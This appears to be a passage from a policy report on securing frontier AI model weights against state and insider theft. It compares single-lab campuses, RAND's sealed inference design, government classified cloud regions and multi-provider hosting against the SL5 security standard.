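Intel gave up the stronger encryption on servers so that it could protect about 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Processors usually handle memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so a terabyte contains roughly 17 billion blocks. To change the encryption with each write, the processor needs a record of the current version of every block. It must also protect those records from tampering, which adds work to every read and write. According to TechRadar, the makers chose deterministic designs because the stronger encryption is difficult to scale.

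Varying the encryption would not be enough to stop DDRop, because the attack doesn't need to recognize values. If the attacker could restore an old block together with its old version record, the processor would still accept it. The processor also needs a freshness check, with at least part of the version record stored where an interposer can't reach it.

No such repair is close for the servers labs now rent. Sakurai judged in 2026 that waiting for robust hardware fixes was unrealistic. Intel is concentrating on TDX and will drop SGX after its next server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The main additions to TDX are trusted connections to other devices and quantum-resistant cryptography, neither of which addresses interposers.

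If the makers fixed memory encryption, the tenant would still have to trust that they had built it correctly and that an attacker could not extract the keys from the processor itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists disturbing a chip's voltage and opening its package among the other physical attacks that can break the protection. These attacks require specialized equipment and possession of the running machine. A top-tier state attacker would probably need help from inside the site to get that possession.

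## Campuses built for a single lab

Until chips can resist physical attacks by the people who handle them, a lab has to limit who gets near its servers. Renting a whole data center keeps out the operator's other customers and can give the lab a say in the construction, but the operator's own staff still work inside. OpenAI and Anthropic both use single-lab campuses that another company owns or runs.

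### Servers, building or whole site

A lab can have exclusive use of its servers, of a building, or of a site with its own control plane. On exclusive servers, no other customer's program runs beside the lab's, so nobody can reach the weights through a flaw in the software that keeps customers apart. An exclusive building also keeps out other customers' technicians, visitors and equipment. But the operator may manage that building with the same control plane that serves its other customers, and an intruder who takes over this software can reach the lab's machines remotely. A separate control plane on the site prevents this and makes SL5's air gap possible.

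| What the lab has to itself | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Other customers' programs on the same machines | Firmware that an earlier customer altered, unless the machines are new; other customers in the building; the shared control plane |
| Building | Other customers' staff, visitors and equipment | The shared control plane; the operator's staff |
| Site and control plane | Break-ins through management software that also serves other customers | Builder, landlord, guards, maintenance staff, the control plane's administrators, and the makers' firmware |

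Keeping other customers out helps against a state, which could otherwise rent a neighboring server through a front company without recruiting anyone. But most of the serious risks don't come from other customers. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarizes Lava Labs' list of ten risks. Of the five that Lava Labs ranks as most severe, only poor isolation between customers results mainly from sharing. The other four (tampered firmware, weak network links, insecure management controllers and compromised supplies) can all occur at a site with one tenant.

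Exclusive servers are also less reassuring when the operator is a competitor. Willison (2026) quotes a stock market filing in which SpaceX describes renting capacity to Anthropic across its Colossus and Colossus II sites. At the time, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

### Who owns and runs the campuses

OpenAI's largest campus, in Abilene, Texas, involves at least four other companies. Lancium found the land and supplied the power infrastructure, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe built eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Press reports quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler name Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl as the site's owners and put Oracle's lease at 15 years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that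 all eight buildings were operating by November 2026, with computing power equal to about a million H100 accelerators. It lists Oracle as the owner of the chips but not as the operator of the facility, so Crusoe's staff may maintain the buildings and Oracle's staff the machines.

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a much shorter chain of companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as an $11 billion campus that Amazon Web Services built for Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 18 buildings in operation. Amazon also owns the chips, its Trainium accelerators. Anthropic has the campus to itself, but a single company, Amazon, designs the chips, runs the site and supplies the evidence that its staff cannot read the weights.

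Anthropic's newer campuses divide these roles differently. In November 2025, Anthropic announced data centers in Texas and New York with the cluster operator Fluidstack, describing them as "custom built for Anthropic". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangement at five sites. At each, a company created for the project owns the buildings and leases them to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

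| | OpenAI in Abilene | Anthropic in New Carlisle | Anthropic's Fluidstack sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Lancium's campus; Crusoe and Blue Owl own the buildings | Amazon | A project company at each site |
| Chips | Oracle | Amazon | AI XPV Platform |
| Day-to-day operation | Oracle, probably with Crusoe | Amazon | Fluidstack |
| Who employs and vets the hall staff | No public detail | No public detail | No public detail |

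Anthropic calls its new approach Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centers, but reports that partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites. The first such facility opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic is still a tenant, though it has more say over the chips than a cloud customer does because it leases them directly.

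Part of the motive is commercial. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and may learn about its business by supplying it. An operator like Fluidstack has less reason than they do to steal the weights for its own use. That helps against the executive in Habryka's argument but does little against a state, which would want to recruit Fluidstack's technicians as much as Amazon's. A younger operator may also have less experience of catching spies.

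The companies have published much about these sites' cost and power supply but very little about their security. None appears to have stated who employs the guards, how it vets technicians, whether the lab may inspect the walls and wiring, or which security level the site should reach. In August 2026, Macquarie (2026) announced a further partnership, Theseus Infrastructure, to develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. The announcement covers ownership, jobs and electricity prices but does not mention security. Operators have good reasons to keep their defenses private, and the contracts may contain strict terms. But without published terms, outsiders can be confident of little more than that these campuses keep other customers out.

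### RAND's sealed inference site

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data center serves the much narrower purpose of running finished models for a limited set of users. It divides the system into strictly separate partitions, so the equipment that receives users' requests can be kept apart from the machines that hold the weights. Breaking into one then does not give access to the other.

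Data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, connect parts of the system. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so no signal can travel back. Because the receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived, the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once. A site that answers questions needs one diode for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. A thief cannot pull data out through the inward diode but could still send weights out through the outward one, disguised as answers.

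RAND therefore adds protocols, the rules for what may pass between partitions, and calls for formal verification of them. Engineers would prove mathematically that the equipment follows those rules, for example that it passes on only messages of an approved form and length. Such a proof would not show whether an answer in the right form contains hidden data, so the volume of answers still matters. At four bytes per token, a site that sends a million 500-token answers a day sends 2 gigabytes. Stealing a terabyte of weights would then take 500 days, even if every answer consisted entirely of stolen data.

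The design also leaves out every feature the site doesn't need, so that engineers have less to verify. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides, illustrates this with a method that starts with the losses a system must prevent and then removes every step and feature it can do without. Comer works at RAND, and the choices in the slides closely resemble those in RAND's report. Each choice makes the site less useful to a lab.

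| Design question | Comer and Young's choice | Likely cost to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Poor fit for live chat |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No web searches by the model, and slow security fixes |
| General or special purpose | Custom-built for one purpose | Hard to reuse the site for training |
| Deliveries | Restricted physical inputs | New models and spare parts arrive rarely |
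| People | As few as possible on site | Broken machines wait for repair |

Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a campus that a partner built for ordinary service will not reach SL5 through extra guards and audits alone.

RAND's claim that proven technology is enough is most convincing for the separate parts. Diodes are commercial products, and Amazon's proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine show that engineers can verify a small, critical program. But nobody has shown that the parts work together in a data center full of accelerators. The claim also seems to conflict with Thiergart and colleagues' finding that today's accelerators lack protections SL5 needs. Both may be right if chips need fewer protections at a site that almost nobody enters and whose software never changes. A prototype would be the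 best test of that.

### Whether a partner could run one

A lab could hire an outside operator more safely if the site had fixed software and few visitors, because the operator would have less to do. The site would need no control plane with outside connections, and technicians would have little reason to enter the machine hall. Suppose a site starts with 10 percent more servers than it needs, and 1 percent of the original number fail each month. The staff could leave failed servers switched off for nine months and then replace them all in one visit. The lab could send its own people to watch that visit, which would be impossible at a campus where technicians replace parts every day.

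An empty hall also has fewer witnesses, so if the partner supplies the guards and monitors the alarms, a few corrupt employees could have hours alone with the machines. The lab would need its own sensors inside that send readings over a one-way link to its security staff. It would also need someone on site who could respond, because staff watching from another city couldn't stop a theft.

Under those conditions, a partner could probably run a sealed site that serves a finished model to a few trusted users. The site could not host the lab's public services or its training. A lab could keep its most dangerous model there and serve weaker ones from an ordinary campus, but it would still have to train the dangerous model somewhere else.

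### Specifying security before construction

The main argument for a single-lab campus is that the lab can be involved before construction starts. IAPS found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. The first draft of the SL5 Standard concentrates on measures that take a long time to put in place for the same reason.

The case for planning security before construction is strongest for the building itself, because an unbroken shell, shielded walls and separate routes for power and cooling are very hard to add around running machines. A lab that is present during construction can also inspect the wiring before the walls cover it. An operator can vet and replace its staff at any time, but a lab has the most bargaining power before it signs the lease, so the lease should give it the right to refuse individual technicians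 and to post its own inspectors.

Chip deliveries don't have to be settled at the design stage either. Global Data Center Hub describes Anthropic's strategy as securing space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic procures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and leases its Broadcom equipment for five years. Some of its agreements for power and facilities run for 20 years. It can therefore demand sealed deliveries and choose better chips with each new generation, but may have to use the same buildings for several generations.

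The existing campuses have probably missed much of this opportunity. The SL5 draft appeared in March 2026, four months after Anthropic announced sites that were due to open that year. Contractors began clearing land in Abilene in May 2024, about eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate, the project that includes the campus. The builders may have had strong private specifications, but they could not have followed the SL5 draft before it existed. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack all contributed to it. The opportunity remains open for Theseus, whose partners were still looking for sites in August 2026.

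### A visible target with the operator still inside

When a campus is built for one lab, an attacker also knows where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that satellite images don't always show who uses a data center, but at these sites the companies have announced it. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* labels the buildings, substation, backup power and cooling on a public satellite view. Epoch AI's sources for Abilene include a permit application with blueprints of the first two buildings.

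A top-tier state attacker could find a site that uses as much electricity as a city even without publicity. Publicity probably helps the attacker more with recruiting insiders and tampering with equipment. An intelligence service knows that anyone who takes a job in the machine halls will work near one lab's models, and that a cooling unit ordered for the site will be installed near them. In a large shared cloud, the same employee or part might go to any of hundreds of buildings. But that anonymity is weak protection, because the cloud's own administrators can look up where a customer's machines are. A campus that the lab owned would be just as easy to find, so visibility is a stronger argument against concentrating the weights in one place than against renting.

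Renting adds the risk that the parties around the lab change. In March 2026, Newsday reported that Crusoe would build two buildings and a power plant for Microsoft next to OpenAI's campus in Abilene. In its announcement of the Theseus sites, Macquarie calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which means the main tenant but not necessarily the only one. Macquarie also names GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, as a part owner of the company that will operate the sites. The lab would need to know what access and influence come with GIC's shares, although having a state investor is not evidence of spying.

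The financing can also bring in new parties. If Fluidstack stops paying rent at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can take over the lease, according to Epoch AI. A competitor would then control the building where Anthropic runs its models. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPU racks, Broadcom can take over that lease or arrange their sale. A lab in this position needs contracts that let it erase or destroy every storage device before a rack changes hands, and the technical means to do so without the operator's help.

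## Government cloud regions and classified facilities

The US government also keeps some of its most sensitive secrets on computers it rents from commercial cloud operators, in separate parts of their clouds called government regions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened one for Top Secret data in 2014, which Amazon describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. If operators can guard state secrets, renting doesn't by itself rule out top-level security. But the government investigates the operator's staff, approves the rooms and can prosecute people who betray it under espionage law, which are powers an AI lab doesn't have.

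### Three tiers of government cloud

The lowest tier holds sensitive but unclassified data. Its usual benchmark is FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's program for approving cloud services for such data. AWS GovCloud, which opened in 2011, belongs to this tier.

A Secret region must meet Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's standard for clouds that hold information classified up to Secret. Thiergart and colleagues explain that IL6 incorporates FedRAMP High and adds rules for national security systems. The department also has an Impact Level 7 for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The intelligence agencies have their own approval process, ICD 503, which covers Secret and Top Secret regions.

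AWS and Microsoft describe the main physical and staffing differences between the tiers.

| | Sensitive unclassified | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate from commercial regions, but customers can reach it over the internet | Private links to classified networks | Full physical and network isolation |
| Operator's staff | US citizens | US citizens with security clearances | US citizens with security clearances, on duty at all hours |
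| Rooms | Commercial data centers | Built to ICD 705 in Microsoft's regions | Government-accredited |
| Approval | FedRAMP High | IL6 and ICD 503 | ICD 503 |

GovCloud would not meet SL5's air-gap requirement because customers can reach it from outside. The two classified tiers come much closer to SL5 because they provide isolation, vetted technicians and outside inspection, which a lab would struggle to get from an ordinary operator.

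### The argument from state secrets

Dave Kasten used a short version of this argument in his exchange with Habryka. In full, it has three premises:

1. Commercial operators run Secret and Top Secret regions for the US government.
2. Those regions can withstand the intelligence services that most want their contents.
3. A lab's weights could have the same protection.

Commercial cloud companies run the US government's cloud regions. The government knows more about espionage than any AI lab does, so its willingness to rent from them is evidence that infrastructure run by others can be highly secure. But it also had reasons other than security to rent, since commercial clouds offer agencies newer software and capacity they don't have to build themselves.

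Defense contractors had generally needed their own computer rooms for classified work. In June 2026, Amazon launched AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which rents them machines with an IL6 authorization. According to MeriTalk, each contractor gets its own tenancy in the Secret regions that the Defense Department uses. The service falls under the same compliance framework that already covers contractors' own classified systems. The government therefore accepts an operator's machines in place of the contractor's for information up to Secret.

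That shows a lab can have strong security without owning its machines. It doesn't settle whether such a region would reach SL5, or whether a lab could use one.

### The attackers and the record

The government designs its classified networks to defend against foreign intelligence services, including those described in RAND's definition of SL5. However, accreditation shows only that a region has the required controls, not that it could stop a top-priority operation by one of those services.

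Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 Standard on top of IL6, and a later version will map the requirements of one to the other. The current draft already adds measures aimed specifically at weights, such as the cap on outbound traffic and accelerators that deny the host access to their memory, both of which a fully compliant IL6 region could lack.

Their size makes model weights easier to guard than documents. A classified report might take up 100 kilobytes, and a spy could memorize its main points. A terabyte of weights is 10 million times larger, and nobody can memorize a useful part of it. A government cloud region that occasionally loses a document might therefore still keep a model safe. However, a thief who does steal a model gets all of its capabilities rather than the one secret in a report.

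No theft from inside AWS's or Microsoft's classified regions appears to be public. But governments rarely announce such losses, so the lack of known breaches is only weak evidence that the regions are secure.

Security clearances don't stop every insider. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and worked for a contractor when he copied a large number of National Security Agency (NSA) files in 2013. He took the files from the government's own systems, so government ownership of the systems didn't prevent the theft either.

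It is plausible but unproven that these regions can withstand top-tier state attackers. The government, which has access to breach reports that outsiders can't see, has judged the risk acceptable for its own secrets. That judgment is some evidence that the regions are secure, but it doesn't prove that they meet SL5.

### Room for a training run

Classified regions were built mainly for storing and analyzing government data, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft publishes how many accelerators its regions contain. In late 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its three government tiers, and that it planned to break ground in 2026. Agencies would get Trainium chips, NVIDIA hardware and tools for training and running models.

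If each accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.3 gigawatts would power roughly 650,000 of them. No single training run could use them all, because the tiers have separate networks. AWS has two regions in each tier, the newest of which is a Secret region that opened in 2025, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). An even split among the six regions would give each about 108,000 accelerators, enough for a very large training run but well short of the largest commercial clusters. Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the capacity, so one region could get much more.

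Scale will therefore probably become less of an obstacle over the next few years. But Amazon is building this capacity for government customers, and a lab that wanted to occupy a whole region for months would have to compete with them for it.

### Whether a lab could use one commercially

AWS's Top Secret cloud is open to "mission partners" in private industry, and Secret Cloud for Industry is designed to admit private companies, but both exist for government work. To use Secret Cloud for Industry, a company must belong to the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for contractors that handle classified information, and accept oversight from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The service is for "contractor-owned classified workloads". A chatbot developed for the public is not classified, so a lab has no obvious way to train one there.

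If the government classified a model's weights to make them eligible for a Secret region, the lab could keep them there but could no longer copy them to ordinary data centers to serve the public. Only people with security clearances could work on them, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers at frontier labs. The lab's researchers would also have to work in secure facilities, because customers of the industry service connect over private lines from their own secure facilities.

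The government could instead create a category for weights that need protection but aren't state secrets. A lab could then train its most capable model in a guarded region and use it internally, much as the SL5 Standard envisages. Under the current rules, a lab can't get the same protection for its weights in most commercial work. This is because of limits on who may enter these regions and what they may run there, and has little to do with the operator's ability to guard the machines.

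### Frontier models on classified networks

Several labs already supply models for these networks. In 2026, the War Department's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, but not Anthropic. Some of the eight companies mainly supply computers, so the list doesn't mean that eight different frontier models are running.

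The Pentagon had earlier used Anthropic's Claude for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had once relied on a single model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then about 90 percent of classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and Michael expected the rest to follow within the month. Users of Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system, had already switched. Michael said they liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found SpaceX's Grok faster than both.

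These deployments are separate from the department's GenAI.mil platform, which more than 1.3 million of its personnel have used. ChatGPT joined the tools approved there for unclassified work on August 31, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). This addition provides no evidence about security on classified networks.

Very little is public about how anyone protects model weights in government cloud regions and classified facilities. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the agreement, OpenAI deploys its models only through a cloud, runs its own safety software and has engineers with clearances working alongside the government. It doesn't put models on "edge devices" (equipment in the field). OpenAI gives the risk of autonomous weapons as its reason, but the rule should also keep copies of the weights off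 hardware that an enemy could capture.

OpenAI's account leaves out where it stores the weights, who holds the encryption keys and which operator's technicians can reach the servers. The contracts don't give these details either. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI's amended contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents about Google's and SpaceX's models have no such section, but they don't include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

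If the same weights are also used to serve the public from ordinary data centers, a thief would target those instead of a government cloud region or classified facility. But a version made only for the government might not be stored anywhere else.

### What only a state can supply

A lab can buy guards, walls and locks for a site it rents or owns. But some of the protection around classified regions comes from powers and knowledge that only a government has. The SL5 Standard uses private substitutes for these where it can.

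| What the state can supply | Private substitute | Main weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance investigations | A disclosure form modeled on the government's, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs | The lab can't search police or intelligence files as the government can |
| Secret intelligence on threats | Commercial threat reports and the lab's own monitoring | They may miss an operation that only a spy agency has detected |
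| Encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified data, known as Type 1 | Commercial devices that meet the public standard FIPS 140-3 at Level 3 | The commercial standard may be too weak against top-tier state attackers |
| Accreditation of the building | Approval by the company's own security chief or site manager | Nobody independent checks the result |
| Attack exercises by state hackers | Commercial penetration tests | Commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced state methods |

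Vetting is probably the most important of these. Under the SL5 draft, the lab repeats its checks every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. People in more sensitive jobs also accept restrictions, such as having to report foreign contacts, and staff at the top level accept limits on later employment. These rules may help a lab notice changes in an employee's life, but the lab can't learn from them that a foreign service has already recruited that person.

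Thiergart and colleagues also question how closely a company can monitor its staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. They have not settled what counts as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens. Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent for exceptions to employment law, and he wants US agencies to develop screening for AI staff along similar lines.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting and self-certification are enough for SL5. If private vetting isn't enough, they see three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers. Owning the data center wouldn't help a lab with vetting, because it would have to vet technicians with the same private sources that an outside operator uses. Under self-certification, a site manager who approves a room may know less than a government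 inspector about how spies have defeated similar rooms, and has a commercial reason to let the room open on time.

An operator of classified regions may have an advantage over an AI lab in protecting model weights, because it already employs cleared technicians and knows how to pass government inspections. A lab would have to build that workforce from nothing. But a clearance is for work with government secrets, and it isn't clear that an operator could assign cleared staff to a private lab's project and keep their clearances active.

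Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. These tests would do more than any other proposal to replace opinion with evidence, because the agencies resemble the attacker that SL5 is meant to stop. Testing both rented and owned sites could also allow a direct comparison, though the government might keep the results secret.

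Some labs can already get part of this help. The 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained allowed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to get military briefings on threats. The briefings were meant to guide the development of their models, and the published text doesn't mention protecting weights. Nevo proposes that intelligence agencies collect information on plans to steal or sabotage AI systems, and that key people at the labs get clearances quickly enough to read it. He also wants the government to share anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes withheld from industry, which could help with the sealed server cases that rented sites need.

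### US policy on high-security AI data centers

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The plan focused on sites for military and intelligence use and didn't require labs to meet any particular security level for their commercial models.

NIST's draft SP 800-239 is the main public result so far. It is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley expects it to have wider effects. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), Wiley notes that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in federal contracts, and that the draft places more of the duties on operators than on tenants or model owners. If those duties entered federal contracts, operators would have to build the controls for their government customers, and a lab could then ask for the same ones. Those controls would probably fall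 well short of SL5, because the draft doesn't cover buildings or staff.

The government has mostly worked on getting AI onto classified networks quickly. The agreements with the eight companies promote an "AI-first" military, and Amazon presents its $50 billion investment as support for the Action Plan. These efforts should put more accelerators in guarded buildings. There is no public sign of a national building program like the one Nevo proposed. A lab that wants state help today has to arrange it largely through its own contracts with the government.

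### Dependence on one government

Government help also gives the government leverage over AI companies. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department insisted on "all lawful purposes", and after talks failed in early 2026, it labeled the company a supply chain risk. When Amazon announced its new government capacity a few months earlier, it had listed Claude among the models that agencies would be able to use.

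A federal judge overturned the ban on Anthropic's services in August 2026, according to The Intercept. But Michael said that the government had applied the "supply chain risk" label under two laws, and in September the second case was still before the federal appeals court in Washington. He maintained that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk in the meantime.

This dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and neither account suggests that it endangered Anthropic's weights. But it shows what could happen to a lab that kept its best model in a government region. If the government ended the arrangement, the lab would have to move the weights to a less secure site or stop using them. The government would also have strong leverage in any dispute over how the model may be used. Labs from other countries would face an even harder choice, because they would be placing their weights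 under a foreign state's control.

Owning the site would remove only part of a lab's dependence on the government. An American lab must obey US law wherever its machines are, and if its technicians needed government clearances, the government could close the site by suspending those clearances. The lab could at least keep the power on and replace the technicians with people it had vetted itself, whereas a tenant in a government region would probably lose all access.

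A lab could reduce the risk by using state help to supplement its own security program. Government investigators could check people the lab had already vetted, and state hackers could test a commercial site that didn't need government accreditation to operate. If relations with the government broke down, the lab would lose some protection but keep its site. This could also work on rented premises if the lease was with a commercial operator and didn't depend on the government's approval.

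## Using several providers at once

A lab can avoid depending on a single government or operator by renting from several operators, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. This protects its supply of computing power but makes its weights easier to steal, because every operator that runs a model holds a copy of the weights and a thief needs only one.

### Who hosts the models

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required it to do all its training and serving on the Azure cloud. Demand outgrew that arrangement, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. In February 2025, OpenAI had to stagger the launch of its GPT-4.5 model because it had "run out of GPUs", and the two companies later renegotiated. OpenAI still uses Azure but now also rents from Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud. AWS runs what OpenAI calls its core AI workloads on hundreds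 of thousands of NVIDIA chips. Google's part includes serving ChatGPT in the US, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, November 2026) reported that OpenAI had also signed a six-year contract with TensorWave for 457 megawatts of AMD accelerators.

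Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Converge Digest lists Google's TPUs as the second main platform for training and Azure's NVIDIA chips as a platform for both training and serving. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of NVIDIA capacity from SpaceX through 2029.

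Besides these companies and Fluidstack, Anthropic has signed six-year deals with several smaller operators. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one for a campus in West Virginia. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another, worth $10 billion, with Volta, a cloud company that had just launched. The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group* reports a third, worth $13.7 billion, with a company that has roots in social media. At least eight companies now host Anthropic's models or have agreed to supply capacity for them.

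Some of this capacity doesn't exist yet. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts by October 2026 but had specific sites for only 5.9 to 9.6 of them. Anthropic may still be able to influence the security of the rest.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each host both labs. An attacker who got deep enough into one of these operators might therefore reach the weights of two frontier labs at once.

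### Why labs spread their work

AI developers use several providers mainly because computing power is scarce. Anthropic rushed to sign cloud deals after demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

Price and bargaining power are also reasons to use several providers. Anthropic has built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip in one of several clouds. Forlini reports that this lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. Such dependence is a risk because Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products and could serve themselves first. Anthropic also says that using several platforms makes its service more resilient.

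Many business customers prefer to buy AI through a cloud they already use. Anthropic advertises its service on AWS as needing no additional credentials or contracts. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, said that many customers have already committed large budgets to their cloud providers (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*).

Customer preference is the weakest of these reasons for copying the weights to another operator. A lab could let customers pay through AWS and still answer their requests from a better-guarded site elsewhere. It would need a copy inside AWS only for customers who insist that their data stay there.

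### How the risks add up

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab uses two hosts and each has a 2 percent chance per year of having the weights stolen. The chance that both keep them safe is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent, so the chance of a theft is about 4.0 percent. Adding a third host with weaker security and a 5 percent yearly risk more than doubles the chance of a theft, to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 8.8 percent.

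This calculation assumes that the hosts' risks are independent, which they are not if the hosts use the same chips or software. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each host's risk comes from a flaw in an accelerator they all use, and that the flaw would expose them all at once. Simple multiplication then counts the flaw three times. Counting it once gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95) ÷ 0.99², or about 6.9 percent. The total is lower, but dropping one host would not remove the risk from the shared flaw.

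The attacker's resources also affect the total. RAND expected even the most capable states to run only a handful of SL5 operations, so a state might make just one serious attempt, presumably at the weakest host.

| Assumption | One host (2%) | Two hosts (2% each) | Three hosts (2%, 2% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries every host, and the risks are independent | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| Attacker tries every host, and all share a flaw worth 1 point | 2.0% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
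| Attacker tries only the weakest host | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

If the attacker makes only one attempt, adding a second, equally secure host doesn't increase the risk, but adding a weaker third host still raises it to 5 percent. The weaker host therefore increases the risk under all three assumptions.

These figures illustrate how risks combine. They are not estimates, because nobody outside a few governments knows how often a top-tier state attacker succeeds against a particular operator. Real attackers also react to defenses, so one host's risk may rise when the others improve their security. Risks would combine the same way for a lab that owned three sites, although a single security team could hold all three to the same rules.

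Running the same model on different kinds of chips, such as Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs, can help a lab stay online, because a fault in one kind leaves the others working. But it also makes the weights harder to keep secret, because an attacker who can defeat the protection on any one kind gets them. The SL5 Standard's paired encryption devices avoid this problem because traffic passes through both, so an attacker has to break both.

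### What else grows with each host

| What grows | What an extra host adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | Technicians, administrators and executives | A state has more people to approach |
| Key-release paths | Another route from the lab's key management system to running machines | The lab forgets to remove a flawed loader from one approved list |
| Regions | More buildings and sometimes more governments | A government orders the operator to cooperate |
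| Attestation systems | Another type of signed report to check | One faulty check releases the key to a false machine |
| Security reviews | Another operator, with its own contractors, to inspect | Inspectors have less time for each site |

In 2025, Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people could reach systems that process Claude's weights. Anthropic has since signed with SpaceX, Nscale, Volta and Rum Group.

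A new operator is also harder to review. Volta may have hired experienced people and designed its security well, but a company that has just launched has no record of catching intruders. This is an example of the concern in Anthropic's August risk report about adding providers with uneven security.

### Data centers abroad

Hosting a model in another country can add staff, regions and legal systems at once. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, are particularly concerned about colocation, in which several companies lease racks in the same building. They say it accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American lab's servers could be one rack away from those of a Chinese company that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws. Landlords rarely disclose their other tenants. Short-term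 local contractors often do the maintenance, and one of them could plant a listening device or swap in an altered part.

Shah and Feldman acknowledge that someone could do this anywhere but think it is much easier overseas, where the US government has fewer legal tools. Within the US, the government could block foreign ownership of a data center or ban an adversary's equipment from one. A January 2025 US rule restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead.

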